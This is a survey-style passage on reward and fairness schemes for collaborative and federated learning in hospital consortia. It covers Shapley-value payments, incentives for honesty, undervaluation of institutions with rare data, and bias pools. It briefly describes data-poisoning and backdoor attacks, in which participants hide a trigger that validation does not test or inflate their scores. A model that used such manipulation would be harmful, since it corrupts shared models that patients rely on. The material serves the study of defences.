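Rewards usually have an upper limit, such as the profit from selling the model. Scaling the semivalues, for instance by dividing each by the largest one as the ρ-Shapley rule does, can keep rewards within this limit. However, the proof that honesty is best then fails, because a participant's submission can also change the largest semivalue. Honesty maximises the average of a participant's semivalue, but not necessarily the average of its ratio to a quantity that also depends on the submission. The paper proves only the weaker result that honesty maximises the ratio of the two averages.

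The participant with the largest semivalue has an even simpler reason to hold back, because it receives the full reward if it contributes just enough to stay ahead.

Sim and colleagues therefore advise the mediator to fix the divisor in advance, for example from historical data, and to cap rewards at the budget. A participant then earns strictly more by being honest than by submitting anything else, unless its honest reward would reach the cap. In that case, it earns the same from any submission that reaches the cap. In a test on synthetic data with a cap of 0.06, a participant that submitted three copies of its data reached the cap and earned as much as it would have by being honest.

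This limits how far the results apply to model rewards, because no participant can receive a better model than the best one available. The paper therefore deals mainly with money. Guaranteeing that nobody loses by joining causes a similar conflict. If every participant is sure to be paid at least its costs, a participant with no data can submit random records and hope for more.

### When there is no hidden validation set

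Hospitals may be unable to find a neutral validation set. The mediator can then test the participants on each other's data.

1. It randomly splits each participant's data into a training part and a held-out part.
2. It uses each held-out part in turn as the validation set and computes every participant's Shapley value from the training parts.
3. It pays each participant the sum of its Shapley values over all the held-out parts except its own.

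The exception is essential because a participant could otherwise choose the data used to score it. Suppose a participant has two measurements, and the mediator will put one in its training data and the other in its held-out data. If the participant submits their average twice, its training data will predict its held-out data perfectly. When the researchers included participants' own held-out data in a test on synthetic data, participants received higher rewards for adding invented records than for submitting honest data.

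Scoring participants on slightly different validation sets makes the rewards less fair. Two participants that contribute equally to every coalition may receive different rewards, unless each scores as well on the other's held-out data as the other does. This is still fairer than an older method that rewards each participant according to how well its data predict everyone else's. With two participants, that method always gives both the same reward, even if one has much more data.

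A dishonest participant can also lower honest participants' rewards, because its false records become part of their test. This happened on all three datasets in the paper's main comparison when one participant added invented records, although the cheater lost money as well. When half of each dataset was held out, copying earned more than honesty on the synthetic data, probably because the copies made up for the data the mediator had set aside. Sim and colleagues therefore recommend small held-out parts.

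### Five ways to cheat on four datasets

The experiments used three participants, one of which tried out different strategies while the other two were honest.

| Task | Data | Model | Did honesty pay best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a synthetic function | 1,000 training points | Gaussian process | Yes |
| Predicting heart disease | 990 records, 297 of them for validation | Logistic regression | Yes |
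| Predicting a power plant's output | 9,568 records, 2,392 of them for validation | Small Bayesian neural network | Yes |
| Classifying blood cells | 10,927 training and 3,007 validation images | Logistic regression on image features | No, copying paid slightly more |

The dishonest participant shared only half of its data, corrupted some of its outputs, submitted three copies, added invented records outside the normal range, or added noise to its inputs. On the first three tasks, each strategy gave it a lower Shapley value than honesty did. The other two participants' Shapley values rose when it withheld data or corrupted outputs, because their own data became more important.

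The blood-cell result is consistent with the theorem because one of the theorem's assumptions did not hold. The prior was too uncertain, so copying data improved the model's predictions by making it more confident. A consortium that agrees on an unsuitable prior may reward copying without noticing.

Larger groups give an idea of how much honesty is worth. The table shows the cheating participant's Shapley value.

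| Strategy | Synthetic function, 20 participants | Blood cells, 6 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.0161 | 1.160 |
| Half of the data | 0.0110 | 1.116 |
| Corrupted outputs | 0.0114 | 1.122 |
| Three copies | 0.0161 | 1.167 |
| Invented records | −0.0058 | 1.140 |
| Noisy inputs | 0.0062 | 1.153 |

According to the paper's caption, honesty gave the highest value on the blood cell data, but copying was 0.6% ahead in the figures. With 20 participants, copying and honesty were practically tied. Withholding half the data reduced the participant's reward by 32% on the synthetic function but only 4% on the blood cell data. The theorem guarantees that honesty earns the highest reward on average, but the difference may be too small to justify collecting or sharing the other half.

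Errors in the validation set are a greater danger. When Sim and colleagues added noise to the validation outputs, honesty remained the best strategy at low noise levels on every task except the blood cells. As the noise increased, sharing only half of the data earned a higher reward than honesty on the synthetic function, and corrupting outputs did so on the other tasks. Incomplete or noisy data make the model less certain, and a less certain model is penalized less when the validation set contains many errors. For the blood cells, the researchers tested error rates of only up to about 4% of labels, so a consortium of hospitals would have to check its validation diagnoses carefully.

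Submitting honest data also stopped being the best choice when the validation data followed a noticeably different formula from the one the participants had learned, or when another participant's data were very noisy. It remained the best choice on the first three tasks when only the mix of inputs in the validation set differed.

### Neural networks and updates

None of these guarantees extends to ordinary neural networks. A Bayesian model computes its probabilities directly from the data and the prior, while an ordinary network is trained by minimising a loss, and this extra step makes it harder to prove that honesty is optimal. Replacing the log-likelihood with accuracy on a hidden validation set does not solve the problem. A participant could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, without changing its score, provided the predicted classes on the validation set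 stayed the same. The Bayesian neural network in the experiments had a single hidden layer of 100 units, and computing the Shapley values for one strategy took about an hour.

Federated learning adds another difficulty, because the server never receives the data and a participant can train on different data each time the server asks for a model. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how to exploit this when the server values separate blocks of each participant's data. To value a hospital's scans from one year, for example, the server needs a model trained without them. The hospital can poison its remaining scans in that run, so that the missing year seems more valuable than it is.

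In tests with three participants, this attack raised the cheater's Shapley value by 139% under federated averaging and by 210% when participants held different examples and different features. It raised the cheater's leave-one-out score under federated averaging more than 500-fold.

Zheng and colleagues propose Truth-Shapley as a remedy. It first computes each participant's Shapley value using only models trained on whole datasets, then divides that value among the participant's data blocks. The attack gained nothing against it. Most methods for collaborative fairness also score whole participants, so servers that use them are already protected against this attack. But the proof assumes that each participant believes no other data would give a better result than its real data. A participant that could trim its data to match a known validation set would not believe this. The tests also involved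 only one round of training, whereas participants in a real project can adapt their updates over hundreds of rounds.

Methods that score updates by their similarity to the aggregate are open to a simpler manipulation. Sim and colleagues point out that a participant can raise its cosine gradient Shapley value by training only on the majority class and leaving out its rare examples.

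## Why contribution scores undervalue institutions with unusual data

Similarity scores penalise honest hospitals that submit their rare cases. Scores based on a validation set can also undervalue these hospitals, because the set may contain few of the patients they help. In *Is Shapley Value fair?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) study Mavericks, participants that hold most or all of the data for some class, such as clinics that specialise in AIDS or in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a rare nerve disease. Only these clinics can train the model to recognise the disease, yet Huang and colleagues argue that Shapley scores give them too little credit.

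### Low scores early, average scores later

Huang and colleagues consider projects in which the server picks a few participants in each round and scores them for that round alone. They start from the influence index, which measures how much one participant's update changes the model's loss. The Shapley value is an average of such changes. They argue that a Maverick scores below average early in training because its data, and therefore its updates, differ from everyone else's. Later, the remaining improvements concern individual classes, and the Maverick's score rises to the average.

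They consider even an average score unfair, because Mavericks usually hold more data than others. Their measure of fairness for one participant in one round is

U = 1 − |q − c|

where q is the participant's share of the round's data and c its share of the total contribution. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images in ten classes. If a Maverick holds all 6,000 images of one class and 49 other participants share the rest equally, it supplies 58% of the data in a round with four of them. With an average score of 20%, its U is 0.62, compared with 0.91 for an ordinary participant with the same score.

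The experiments used Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 50 participants and five in each round. A single Maverick's Shapley value changed as predicted, and with two or three Mavericks the values were close to average. However, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's accuracy rose so quickly that there was almost no early phase of low scores. Their evidence is therefore stronger for average scores than for low ones.

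The mathematical argument is even weaker. Huang and colleagues define influence as the loss with the participant minus the loss without it, so a participant that lowers the loss gets a negative number. They derive that leaving out a Maverick raises the loss more than leaving out an ordinary participant does, and conclude that the Maverick has less influence. But its number is lower only because removing it harms the model more. The argument does hold for the part of the Shapley value that measures what a participant achieves alone, where a Maverick scores badly because a model trained on one class is of little use.

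### Why single rounds mislead

These scores are better judged by what the model would lose without the participant over the whole project than by data size, because having many images of one class does not make that class more important. By this standard, scoring each round separately can seriously undervalue a Maverick.

Suppose a test covers ten classes, each worth 10 points of accuracy. Any ordinary participant can teach the model nine of them, and only the Maverick can teach the tenth. The Maverick then adds 10 points to every coalition, and the ordinary participants split 90 points equally.

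| Participants compared | Maverick's Shapley value | Each ordinary participant's |
|---|---|---|
| One round: the Maverick and 4 others | 10 | 22.5 |
| Whole project: the Maverick and 49 others | 10 | 1.8 |

In a single round, the Maverick appears to contribute less than half as much as anyone else. Over the whole project, it contributes more than five times as much as any other participant, because 45 others could have replaced the four who joined it in that round. Zeng, Tian and colleagues make a related criticism, that existing Shapley methods do not account for how an update's influence carries over into later rounds.

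If all five hospitals took part in every round, there would be no sampling problem, but the Maverick would still get 10 points and the others 22.5 each. Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024) found this pattern with four ordinary participants and one Maverick in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*. The Maverick helped raise the model's accuracy on MNIST, but its average Shapley reward was considerably lower than the others'. Its value is low because its class makes up only a tenth of the test, not because the Shapley formula is at fault.

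### FedEMD and the timing of Mavericks

Huang and colleagues responded with FedEMD, a rule for choosing participants rather than paying them. They had found that including a Maverick in every round harms accuracy in the long run, so the rule selects Mavericks often at first and rarely later.

1. Every participant reports once how its data are divided among the classes, and the server adds the reports up to get the overall mix.
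2. For each participant, the server computes the distance g between its mix and the overall one. It uses the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution one would have to move to turn it into the other.
3. In each round t, it also computes the distance c between the participant's mix and that of all the data used so far.
4. It selects participants with probabilities proportional to e^(α·g − t·β·c), where α and β are settings.

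A Maverick's large g raises its chances of being selected in early rounds, but as t grows, the term with c dominates and lowers them. The table shows how many rounds each method needed to reach 99% of random selection's accuracy when the server averages locally trained models.

| Data | Random selection | Best of three other methods | FedEMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72 | 51 | 40 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 111 | 92 | 80 |
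| CIFAR-10 | 143 | 120 | 107 |
| STL-10 (small photographs) | 180 | 153 | 95 |

FedEMD needed 25% to 47% fewer rounds than random selection. This advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10 when participants sent single gradients instead of trained models (140 rounds against 141).

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In tests by Yang and colleagues with 50 participants and two Mavericks, FedEMD reached about 74% accuracy on MNIST, the same as random selection. A hospital consortium in which everyone takes part in every round does not need a selection rule. FedEMD also requires hospitals to disclose their case mix, and the server cannot check these reports, so a participant could falsely claim to hold a rare class to be chosen more often.

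### The validation set decides who contributes

If a hospital's data raise the model's accuracy by 30 points for minority patients and lower it by 1 point for everyone else, the hospital's leave-one-out contribution is 30p − (1 − p) points, where p is the share of minority patients in the validation set.

| Minority share of validation set | Contribution, in points |
|---|---|
| 2% | −0.38 |
| 3.2% | 0 |
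| 20% | +5.2 |
| 50% | +14.5 |

The hospital's data and the resulting model are the same in every row. At 2%, a server that rewards members by contribution would rate the hospital as harmful, but at 20% the hospital might be among the most valuable members. The Shapley value has the same weakness.

A small validation set makes this worse. With 500 patients, 2% of them from the minority, the score depends on about three minority patients the model now diagnoses correctly and about five others it now gets wrong.

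A more balanced set does not help if the server uses it in the wrong way. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (Kuznetsov and Wang, 2026) trained a copy of the shared model on 500 held-out CIFAR-10 images in each round and used the resulting update as a reference. Its method, FedTSV, gives a coalition a high value if its average update is close to the reference. FedTSV computes Shapley values from these coalition values, sums them over the rounds, and uses the totals as weights for averaging, setting negative totals to zero.

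In one test, 50 of 100 participants had an even mix of classes, 30 were honest but had very uneven mixes, and 20 had deliberately scrambled their labels. FedTSV gave zero weight to all 20 participants with scrambled labels, but also to many of the 30 honest participants with uneven data. Others in the uneven group had weights as high as those of participants with even data. FedTSV still produced the most accurate model of the four methods tested, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that many honest participants had zero weight. If these weights had determined rewards, those participants would have received nothing.

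### How similarity scores remove an honest hospital

Similarity scores don't need a validation set, but they judge each institution by how closely it matches the majority. Suppose ten honest hospitals train a model together. Nine have similar patients and send the update (1, 0), while the tenth treats a different disease and sends (0, 1). Under the RFFL rule of Xu and Lyu, each hospital starts with a reputation of 0.1, and the server removes any hospital whose reputation is below 1/30 (about 0.033).

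In the first round the combined update points in the direction (0.9, 0.1). Its cosine similarity is 0.99 with the nine hospitals' updates and 0.11 with the tenth's. The tenth hospital's reputation falls, and it keeps falling because reputation is self-reinforcing.

| After round | Tenth hospital's reputation | Each other hospital's reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.103 |
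| 2 | 0.051 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.108 |

The server permanently removes the tenth hospital in round four. A free rider that sent noise at right angles to the other updates would have the same reputation in every round, so the score cannot distinguish the only expert on a disease from a participant that did no work.

This is an extreme case, since real hospitals' updates have much in common because every model must first learn what scans look like in general. By the same calculation, the server would keep the tenth hospital if its update had a similarity of about 0.3 or more with the others'. At 0.5, the hospital would receive only about half as many entries of each update as the others.

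Tests with real data show the same effect. Ukaye and colleagues gave rare classes to only some participants and measured how well the shared model learned those classes under different ways of weighting updates.

| Weighting | Rare-class accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Rare-class accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 82% | 40% |
| Accuracy on a validation set (CFFL) | 83% | 45% |
| Similarity of whole updates (cosine gradient) | 0% | 0% |
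| Similarity in the last layer, class by class (ShapFed) | 82% | 38% |
| Evidence for each class (CELM) | 91% | 61% |

The cosine gradient method never learned the rare classes. CFFL used a validation set with the same mix of data as the participants, and its CIFAR-10 results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 18 points.

Filters against poisoning have the same bias, because they assume that honest updates lie close together. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Heroes*, call this the "Hero Penalty", where heroes are honest outliers with unique and useful data. They measured how often a score ranks a hero above another honest participant, which would be 0.5 by chance. Krum, the simpler predecessor of Multi-Krum, scored 0.32 on handwritten characters, and the trimmed mean scored 0.36 on chest X-rays, so both tended to rank heroes below ordinary participants.

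MURIM's reliability filter also removed honest participants in image tasks when their data were uneven. In Madabushi and colleagues' tests, the strictest thresholds removed an average of 3.8 of the 90 honest participants on MNIST and 3.7 on Fashion-MNIST.

### Giving difficult classes more weight

Yang and colleagues' remedy, FedMS, changes what the Shapley value measures. The server computes a separate Shapley value for each class, using the model's accuracy on that class, and combines the values with weights that favour classes the model handles badly. The weight of class c is

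βᶜ = e^((1 − Vᶜ)/T) / Σ e^((1 − V)/T)

where Vᶜ is the accuracy on class c, the sum runs over all classes, and T is a setting called the temperature. A lower temperature makes the weights more unequal.

Suppose the model is right for 70% of patients with a rare disease and 89% of patients with a common one. A hospital has a Shapley value of 30 points for the rare disease and −1 for the common one. At T = 1 the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so the hospital scores 16.0. At T = 0.1 they are 0.87 and 0.13, and it scores 26.0. Equal weights would give 14.5, so at T = 1 most of the improvement comes from scoring each class separately, regardless of its size.

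With two Mavericks among 50 participants, FedMS reached 83% accuracy on MNIST, while six other selection methods reached 74–75%. Each Maverick held one of the ten digits, so a model that never learned those digits could reach at most about 80%. On CIFAR-10, FedMS reached 65% and the others 60–63%. Mavericks received higher rewards than ordinary participants, which Yang and colleagues call fairer. But the weights are designed to produce this result, and the comparison had no independent standard of what the Mavericks deserved.

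FedMS requires access to each participant's update, which rules out secure aggregation. It also requires a labelled validation set that includes the rare classes. By definition, only the Maverick has many such examples, so it would probably have to hand over some of its patients' records. These records may be the easiest to trace back to individuals, because few people have the disease. The class-wise scores also reveal which hospital treats which condition.

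Yang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could pretend to be Mavericks and that real Mavericks could exploit the system. Attackers seem able to do this because accuracy on a class measures only the share of its patients that the model recognises. An update can therefore raise accuracy on the rare disease by making the model diagnose it more often, without any knowledge of the disease. If this gains 10 points on the rare disease and loses 5 on the common one, the attacker scores 8 at T = 0.1, but would score −4.7 on a validation set with 2% rare cases. A real Maverick could also raise its score by releasing its data slowly, because each point of accuracy counts for more while its class is still difficult.

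The journal version, *Rewarding the Rare* (Yang, Buyukates and Markopoulou, 2025), reports that FedMS still improves the model when adversaries and free riders take part. This is evidence of robustness, but a participant that tries to damage the model behaves differently from one that inflates its score on a rare class.

Scoring by class also helps only hospitals with rare diagnoses. Hospitals whose patients differ in age or ethnic origin may see the same diseases in the same proportions as other hospitals, in which case class-wise weighting gives them no extra credit. To correct for this, the server would need validation data labelled by patient group, which is more sensitive than data labelled only by diagnosis.

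### Class-wise scores without validation data

CELM, the best method in the rare-class comparison, scores participants by how confident their models can become about each class, so it needs no validation set. Unlike the cosine gradient method, it also distinguishes free riders from honest participants when a Maverick takes part.

The server sees every update and can estimate each hospital's case mix, so the hospitals reveal much of this information even though they share no records.

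CELM is also easy to cheat because it scores confidence, not correct answers. A participant can raise its model's confidence in a class by increasing one number, the constant that the last layer adds to that class's score. In the earlier example with three hospitals, hospital C had most of the rare cases and ranked first with a score of 0.43. If hospital A inflated its evidence for the rare disease from 1 to 20, A's score would rise from 0.37 to 0.68 and C's would fall to 0.12. Zheng and colleagues note that studies of data valuation often assume participants are truthful, although participants have a practical motive to exaggerate.

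### Telling useful outliers from saboteurs

Cheng and colleagues use a single score, HGS-Shapley, to try to reward heroes and exclude attackers. The server compresses the updates, groups similar ones together and computes a Shapley value for each group from the fall in validation loss. It then divides each group's value among its members according to how well their updates match the direction that would reduce the validation loss, giving nothing to members whose updates point the other way.

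On chest X-rays split among 100 participants, this score ranked heroes above other honest participants 99% of the time. A much slower approximation of the Shapley value did equally well, and the faster GTG-Shapley reached 80%. So Shapley scores can rank participants with unusual data highly if the validation set represents that data. Cheng and colleagues assume a trusted, representative validation set, but the hospital in the example with 2% minority patients would probably get nothing under their rule.

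They also tested an attacker that knows the scoring rule and poses as a hero. It enlarges the useful part of its update and hides a backdoor in a direction that the validation set does not test. These attackers scored below honest participants 92% of the time, compared with 99% for attackers that simply swapped diagnoses. The attackers posing as heroes still received about a tenth of a hero's reward. The theory does not cover strategic participants.

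Rewards within a group are also extremely unequal. At the recommended setting, one honest member can receive 148 times another's reward because its updates match the validation set moderately better. This helps to find heroes, but the rewards are far from proportional to contribution.

Compression also gives only limited privacy protection. It made patients' scans much harder to reconstruct from the updates, but the server does the compressing, so it first receives the uncompressed updates. If participants protected themselves by strictly limiting the size of their updates, the score's rank correlation with the reference Shapley values would fall from 0.96 to 0.68.

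### Balanced validation data

The simplest remedy is to give each class or patient group a fixed weight in the validation set, whatever its share of patients. This needs no new scoring method, and the consortium can agree on the weights before anyone knows who will gain. But choosing the weights means judging whose diagnoses matter, and in the earlier example the choice changes the hospital's score from −0.38 to +14.5 points.

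Someone still has to supply the rare patients' records, with group labels if the weights apply to groups. A hospital that supplies its own records can choose cases that its model already handles well. Hospitals could instead keep the records and test the models on site, but the server would have to trust the results they report, and each hospital would see models built from the others' updates.

Sim and colleagues propose that consortia without a neutral validation set never score a participant on its own held-out records. This safeguard is especially bad for Mavericks. If only one hospital has patients with a certain disease, none of the records used to score it will contain that disease, so the hospital would earn nothing for training the model to recognise it, even though the rule works as intended. Patient records from an outside source, such as a disease registry or a hospital that does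 not take part, would solve this, but for the rarest conditions there may be no such source.

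## What contribution-based rewards do to institutions serving minority populations

A low contribution score does little harm until a consortium uses it to set a hospital's payment or the quality of the model it receives. The low score then harms the hospital's patients. Hospitals with few patients, or with patients unlike those at other hospitals, are most at risk, and many of them serve minority populations.

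### From a low score to a wrong diagnosis

Hospital C in the earlier example has few scans, but they come from types of patients that hospitals A and B rarely see. Under rewards proportional to Shapley values, A receives the full model, which is 32 percentage points more accurate than guessing, and C receives one that is 12.8 points more accurate. A's model is wrong for 180 of every 1,000 patients and C's for 372, although the server could easily give C the same model as A.

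C still does better than it would by training alone, but it might leave if computing and legal work cost more than its 8.8-point gain is worth. The accuracy of A and B's model would then fall from 82% to 74%, probably mostly because it would do worse on patients like C's, some of whom also visit A and B. If these patients made up a fifth of the test set and accounted for the whole drop, the model's accuracy for them would fall by 40 points.

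Taik and colleagues call this problem collaboration bias and warn of a feedback loop in which incentives that undervalue rare data push out the institutions that hold them. Pandl and colleagues describe a financial version, in which a hospital whose patients the model serves badly earns less, can afford less equipment, and so treats those patients worse. Neither group measured such a loop in a real federation.

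Taik and colleagues also criticise how researchers describe these penalties. Researchers working on defences against attacks often acknowledge that a filter may exclude honest participants, and they include ways to correct the mistake. Papers on collaborative fairness, by contrast, frequently present a low contributor's penalty as just, which leaves little room to ask whether that participant lacked resources.

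### Money instead of weaker models

A consortium can avoid giving any member a weaker model by giving everyone the full model and paying contributors in money. If each point of accuracy is again worth €1,000, the hospitals, which hold 5,000, 4,000 and 1,000 scans, share €32,000 in the ratio of their Shapley values, 15:11:6.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the reward is a model | 82% | 73.5% | 62.8% |
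| Accuracy if the reward is money | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Gain if an outside funder pays | €15,000 | €11,000 | €6,000 |
| Gain if all three pay in equally | €4,333 | €333 | −€4,667 |
| Gain if they pay in by number of scans | −€1,000 | −€1,800 | €2,800 |

The three payment arrangements use the same contribution scores, yet C gains money under two and loses money under the third. Who pays into the pool therefore matters as much to a small hospital as how the consortium measures contributions. Even if C loses €4,667, joining is still a good bargain, because its model is 28 points more accurate than the one it could train alone. But the money must come out of its budget, and a hospital with poor patients may struggle to find it.

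Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, raise two objections to using money as a reward. First, it is unclear who should provide the money and how much an update is worth. Second, a payment that depends on all of training arrives only at the end, so participants can't know in advance what they will get. Pandl and colleagues suggest that the money could come from an outside funding agency, deposits by the members, or a share of later revenue from the model. Only the outside agency spares the hospitals the risk of paying in more than they get back.

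### Whether equal models exploit hospitals with good data

Hospital A may have spent years collecting and labelling its scans. If C receives the same model, it benefits from work it did not do. *FedCMC* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument specifically for hospitals, saying that equal rewards are unfair to high contributors and may discourage them from taking part.

This is a good argument for compensating A, but giving C a weaker model does not compensate A. It is useful only as a threat, which can work on a hospital that could collect more data but chooses not to, as in the schedule by Karimireddy and colleagues. A hospital with few patients cannot respond by collecting more, so the server would have to carry out the threat, and the patients would suffer for a shortage that nobody chose.

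The argument about exploitation also concerns cost, which the Shapley value does not measure. A large hospital may collect thousands of scans during routine care, while a small one may pay more for each label. If the complaint is that one hospital paid for something others use, the direct remedy is to reimburse that hospital's costs.

The more practical worry is that A will leave, but in this example it would leave only if it were very hostile to the others. Even then, B and C could train a model without it that is 22 points better than guessing, so C's patients would be far better off than under proportional rewards. At least with these numbers, the risk of losing A does not justify proportional rewards from the point of view of C's patients.

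The case for unequal models is stronger among competing firms of similar size. Taik and colleagues accept that contribution-based rewards may seem reasonable where participants have equal power, but object to them where participants have unequal resources. They also ask why members need additional incentives when they already gain a better model. Even if a hospital deliberately contributes nothing, charging it a fee would be better than giving it a worse diagnostic tool, because its patients are not to blame.

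### Influence as a reward

A consortium can also reward contributors with influence over the shared model. FedCMC gives centres with higher contributions more weight in the average, so that the model fits their patients better. Each centre then fine-tunes the model on its own data.

Li and colleagues tested this on MRI scans from 902 patients with endometrial cancer, a cancer of the lining of the womb. The model predicted whether the tumour had grown into the muscle wall. The researchers combined the four hospitals that supplied the data into three centres. A centre's contribution depends on the accuracy of its local model and on how many patients remain after the method discards redundant ones. The largest centre kept 57% of its 300 training patients and the smallest kept 89% of its 65. This raises the smallest centre's share of the data from 12% to 19%, so the measure is fairer to small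 hospitals than data size alone.

The final models reached an AUC of 0.83 at the largest centre, 0.88 at the middle one and 0.90 at the smallest. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Fine-tuning may have protected the smallest centre from the effects of its low influence, but its test set had only 43 patients, six of them without invasion, so its AUC is very uncertain. Influence is a questionable reward for hospitals with unusual patients, because every increase in a large hospital's weight moves the shared model further from one that fits those patients.

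### Separate payments for accuracy and for low bias

Pandl and colleagues keep one shared model and reward hospitals for accuracy and low bias. They measure accuracy by the model's AUC, and bias by the difference in AUC between two groups, such as women and men. The Shapley value can divide both accuracy and this difference among the hospitals. A hospital's share of the difference is positive if its data push the model towards the favoured group.

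Each goal has its own pool of money, including one for accuracy and one for bias. The accuracy pool pays each hospital in proportion to its Shapley value for accuracy, and part of the pool stays unspent unless the model is perfect.

1. The consortium pays out the fraction 1 − |U| of the pool, where U is the model's bias.
2. It finds the hospital that contributes most to the bias. This hospital receives nothing.
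3. Every other hospital is paid in proportion to the gap between its contribution to the bias and that of the worst hospital.

Suppose the shared model in the earlier example is 4 points better for majority patients than for minority patients. A contributes +5 points to this gap, B +3 and C −4. Their distances from A's contribution are 0, 2 and 9 points, so C receives nine elevenths of the payout. The table also includes the €32,000 paid for accuracy.

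| Size of bias pool | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €15,000 | €11,000 | €6,000 |
| €8,000 | €15,000 | €12,396 | €12,284 |
| €32,000 | €15,000 | €16,585 | €31,135 |

With a small bias pool, C earns about as much as B, and with a large one it earns twice as much as A. The members have to agree on the sizes of the pools, just as they have to agree on the mix of patients in a validation set.

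To test the scheme, Pandl and colleagues simulated six institutions, two from each of three public collections of chest X-rays (NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC). All six held the same number of scans. The two institutions from a collection had either similar patients or patients who differed by sex or age. In the most extreme cases, one had only women and the other only men, or one had patients from the youngest 30% and the other from the oldest 30%. The researchers repeated each experiment 40 times.

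The shared model favoured women and young patients no matter how the scans were divided, and the age gap was much larger than the sex gap. Institutions with only female patients, or only young ones, earned less from the bias pool than their counterparts in all three collections, because their data pushed the model further towards the group it already favoured. Institutions that treated only older patients had contributed less to accuracy in two of the three collections, but their rewards from the bias pool more than made up for the shortfall.

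The NIH institution with only female patients earned less from both the accuracy pool and the bias pool than the one with only male patients. By the published Shapley values, it earned about 4.0 units from the accuracy pool, compared with 5.7 for the other. Women were in the minority in all three collections, with 41% to 47% of the scans, but the model still worked better for them. The bias pool therefore helps hospitals whose patients get worse results from the model, which may not be the hospitals whose patients are in the minority.

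The experiments did not cover race, ethnicity or insurance status. If a model worked worse for an ethnic minority, a hospital with many patients from that minority should earn more from a bias pool, but this remains a prediction. The direction of the reported effects is more reliable than the exact payments. The preprint's text swaps the accuracy payments of the NIH and CheXpert institutions relative to its own table of Shapley values, and in one case the payments for low sex bias add up to more than the pool.

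The bias rule pays by relative distance, which is a serious weakness. If three hospitals contribute 0.11, 0.10 and 0.10 points to the bias, the first gets nothing and the other two each get half the payout, even though their contributions are practically identical. Random variation between training runs could decide who is paid. The incentive to reduce the overall bias is also weak, since cutting it from 10 points to 2 raises the payout by only 9%.

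Pandl and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to tell before training which group the model will favour. A hospital that pays a deposit therefore doesn't know whether its patients' data will earn or lose it money. A large hospital can absorb a loss more easily than a small one.

Rewards for accuracy also depended on label quality. When the researchers made 2.5% to 7.5% of the labels wrong at one institution in each pair, its reward fell and the other's rose. In the pair with the largest change, the reward fell from 5.2 units to 3.0 for the institution with wrong labels and rose to 7.9 for the other. This gives hospitals a reason to check their labels, but checking takes medical experts' time, and a hospital that cannot spare it would in effect lose some of its reward to one that can.

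### Contributions to more than accuracy

A bias pool makes sense only if the hospitals that improve accuracy are not always the ones that reduce bias. Pejo (2026) tested this more broadly in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* by scoring participants on four qualities of the shared model.

- **Accuracy** is the share of correct predictions.
- **Reliability** is the share of predictions that stay the same when random noise is added to the input.
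- **Resilience** is the share of correct predictions that survive a deliberate attempt to fool the model with small changes to the input.
- **Fairness** here means demographic parity, which requires the model to give a certain prediction equally often inside and outside a sensitive group.

The tests used income records, small photographs and film reviews, with four or 20 participants. No participant led on all four qualities, and some that improved accuracy made the model less fair or easier to fool. With 20 participants, the rank correlations between the accuracy scores and the other scores all lay between −0.08 and 0.08. With four participants, they ranged from −0.39 to 0.31, and 11 of the 16 were above 0.1 or below −0.1. Pejo concludes that the scores are largely independent, and that rewarding accuracy alone may penalise participants that make a model trustworthy.

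The conclusion is plausible, but low correlations are weak evidence for it. Most of the scores varied a lot, and scores that are mainly noise would also be uncorrelated. In half the settings, all participants had the same kind of data, so there were few real differences to find. For the photographs, the sensitive group was just a set of images converted to greyscale.

Demographic parity would also be a bad goal for most diagnostic models. If a disease is twice as common among older patients, a correct model diagnoses it twice as often in that group. A hospital consortium would do better to compare error rates between groups, much as the bias pools compare AUCs.

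### Training for the hospital that does worst

Other methods use no payments and instead change the training so that the shared model works about equally well for every participant. *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* (Jiang, Roth and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to agnostic federated learning, a 2019 method that optimises the model for the participant that currently does worst. The later q-fair learning is less extreme. It raises each participant's loss F to the power q + 1, which weights that participant's gradient in proportion to F^q.

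Suppose the loss is 0.2 at one hospital and 0.6 at another of the same size. At q = 0 they have equal influence, as in plain averaging. At q = 1 the second has three times the influence of the first, and at q = 2 it has nine times. As q grows further, almost all the influence shifts to the hospital with the highest loss. Unlike contribution-based weighting, this gives a hospital more influence when the model performs poorly on its patients.

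q-fair learning can't distinguish patients who are hard to diagnose from bad labels or images. In tests by Lin and colleagues, where up to 90% of a participant's data contained added noise, it reached 10% accuracy on handwritten digits, no better than guessing, while plain averaging reached 48%. They explain that the participants with the noisiest data got the most weight. Accuracy that low suggests that training failed completely, perhaps because of the settings, so it should not count as the usual loss of accuracy from pursuing equality.

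### FedCE and unusual hospitals

Jiang and colleagues designed their method, FedCE, to meet both aims. In each round, it measures each hospital's contribution in two parts, and it uses these measurements to help hospitals that are poorly served.

1. The direction part is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the hospital's update and the combined update of all the others.
2. The error part is the error that a model built without the hospital makes on the hospital's own validation data.

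FedCE multiplies or adds the two parts, accumulates the results over the rounds, and uses them as averaging weights. Unlike RFFL, which rewards a hospital for agreeing with the group, FedCE rewards it for differing.

In the earlier example, RFFL expelled the one hospital of ten that treated a different disease. Under FedCE, the direction part is 1 for that hospital and 0.008 for each of the others, so it has 93% of the total. A free rider sending noise at right angles to the others' updates would also have 93%, so this part of FedCE would give either one control of the model.

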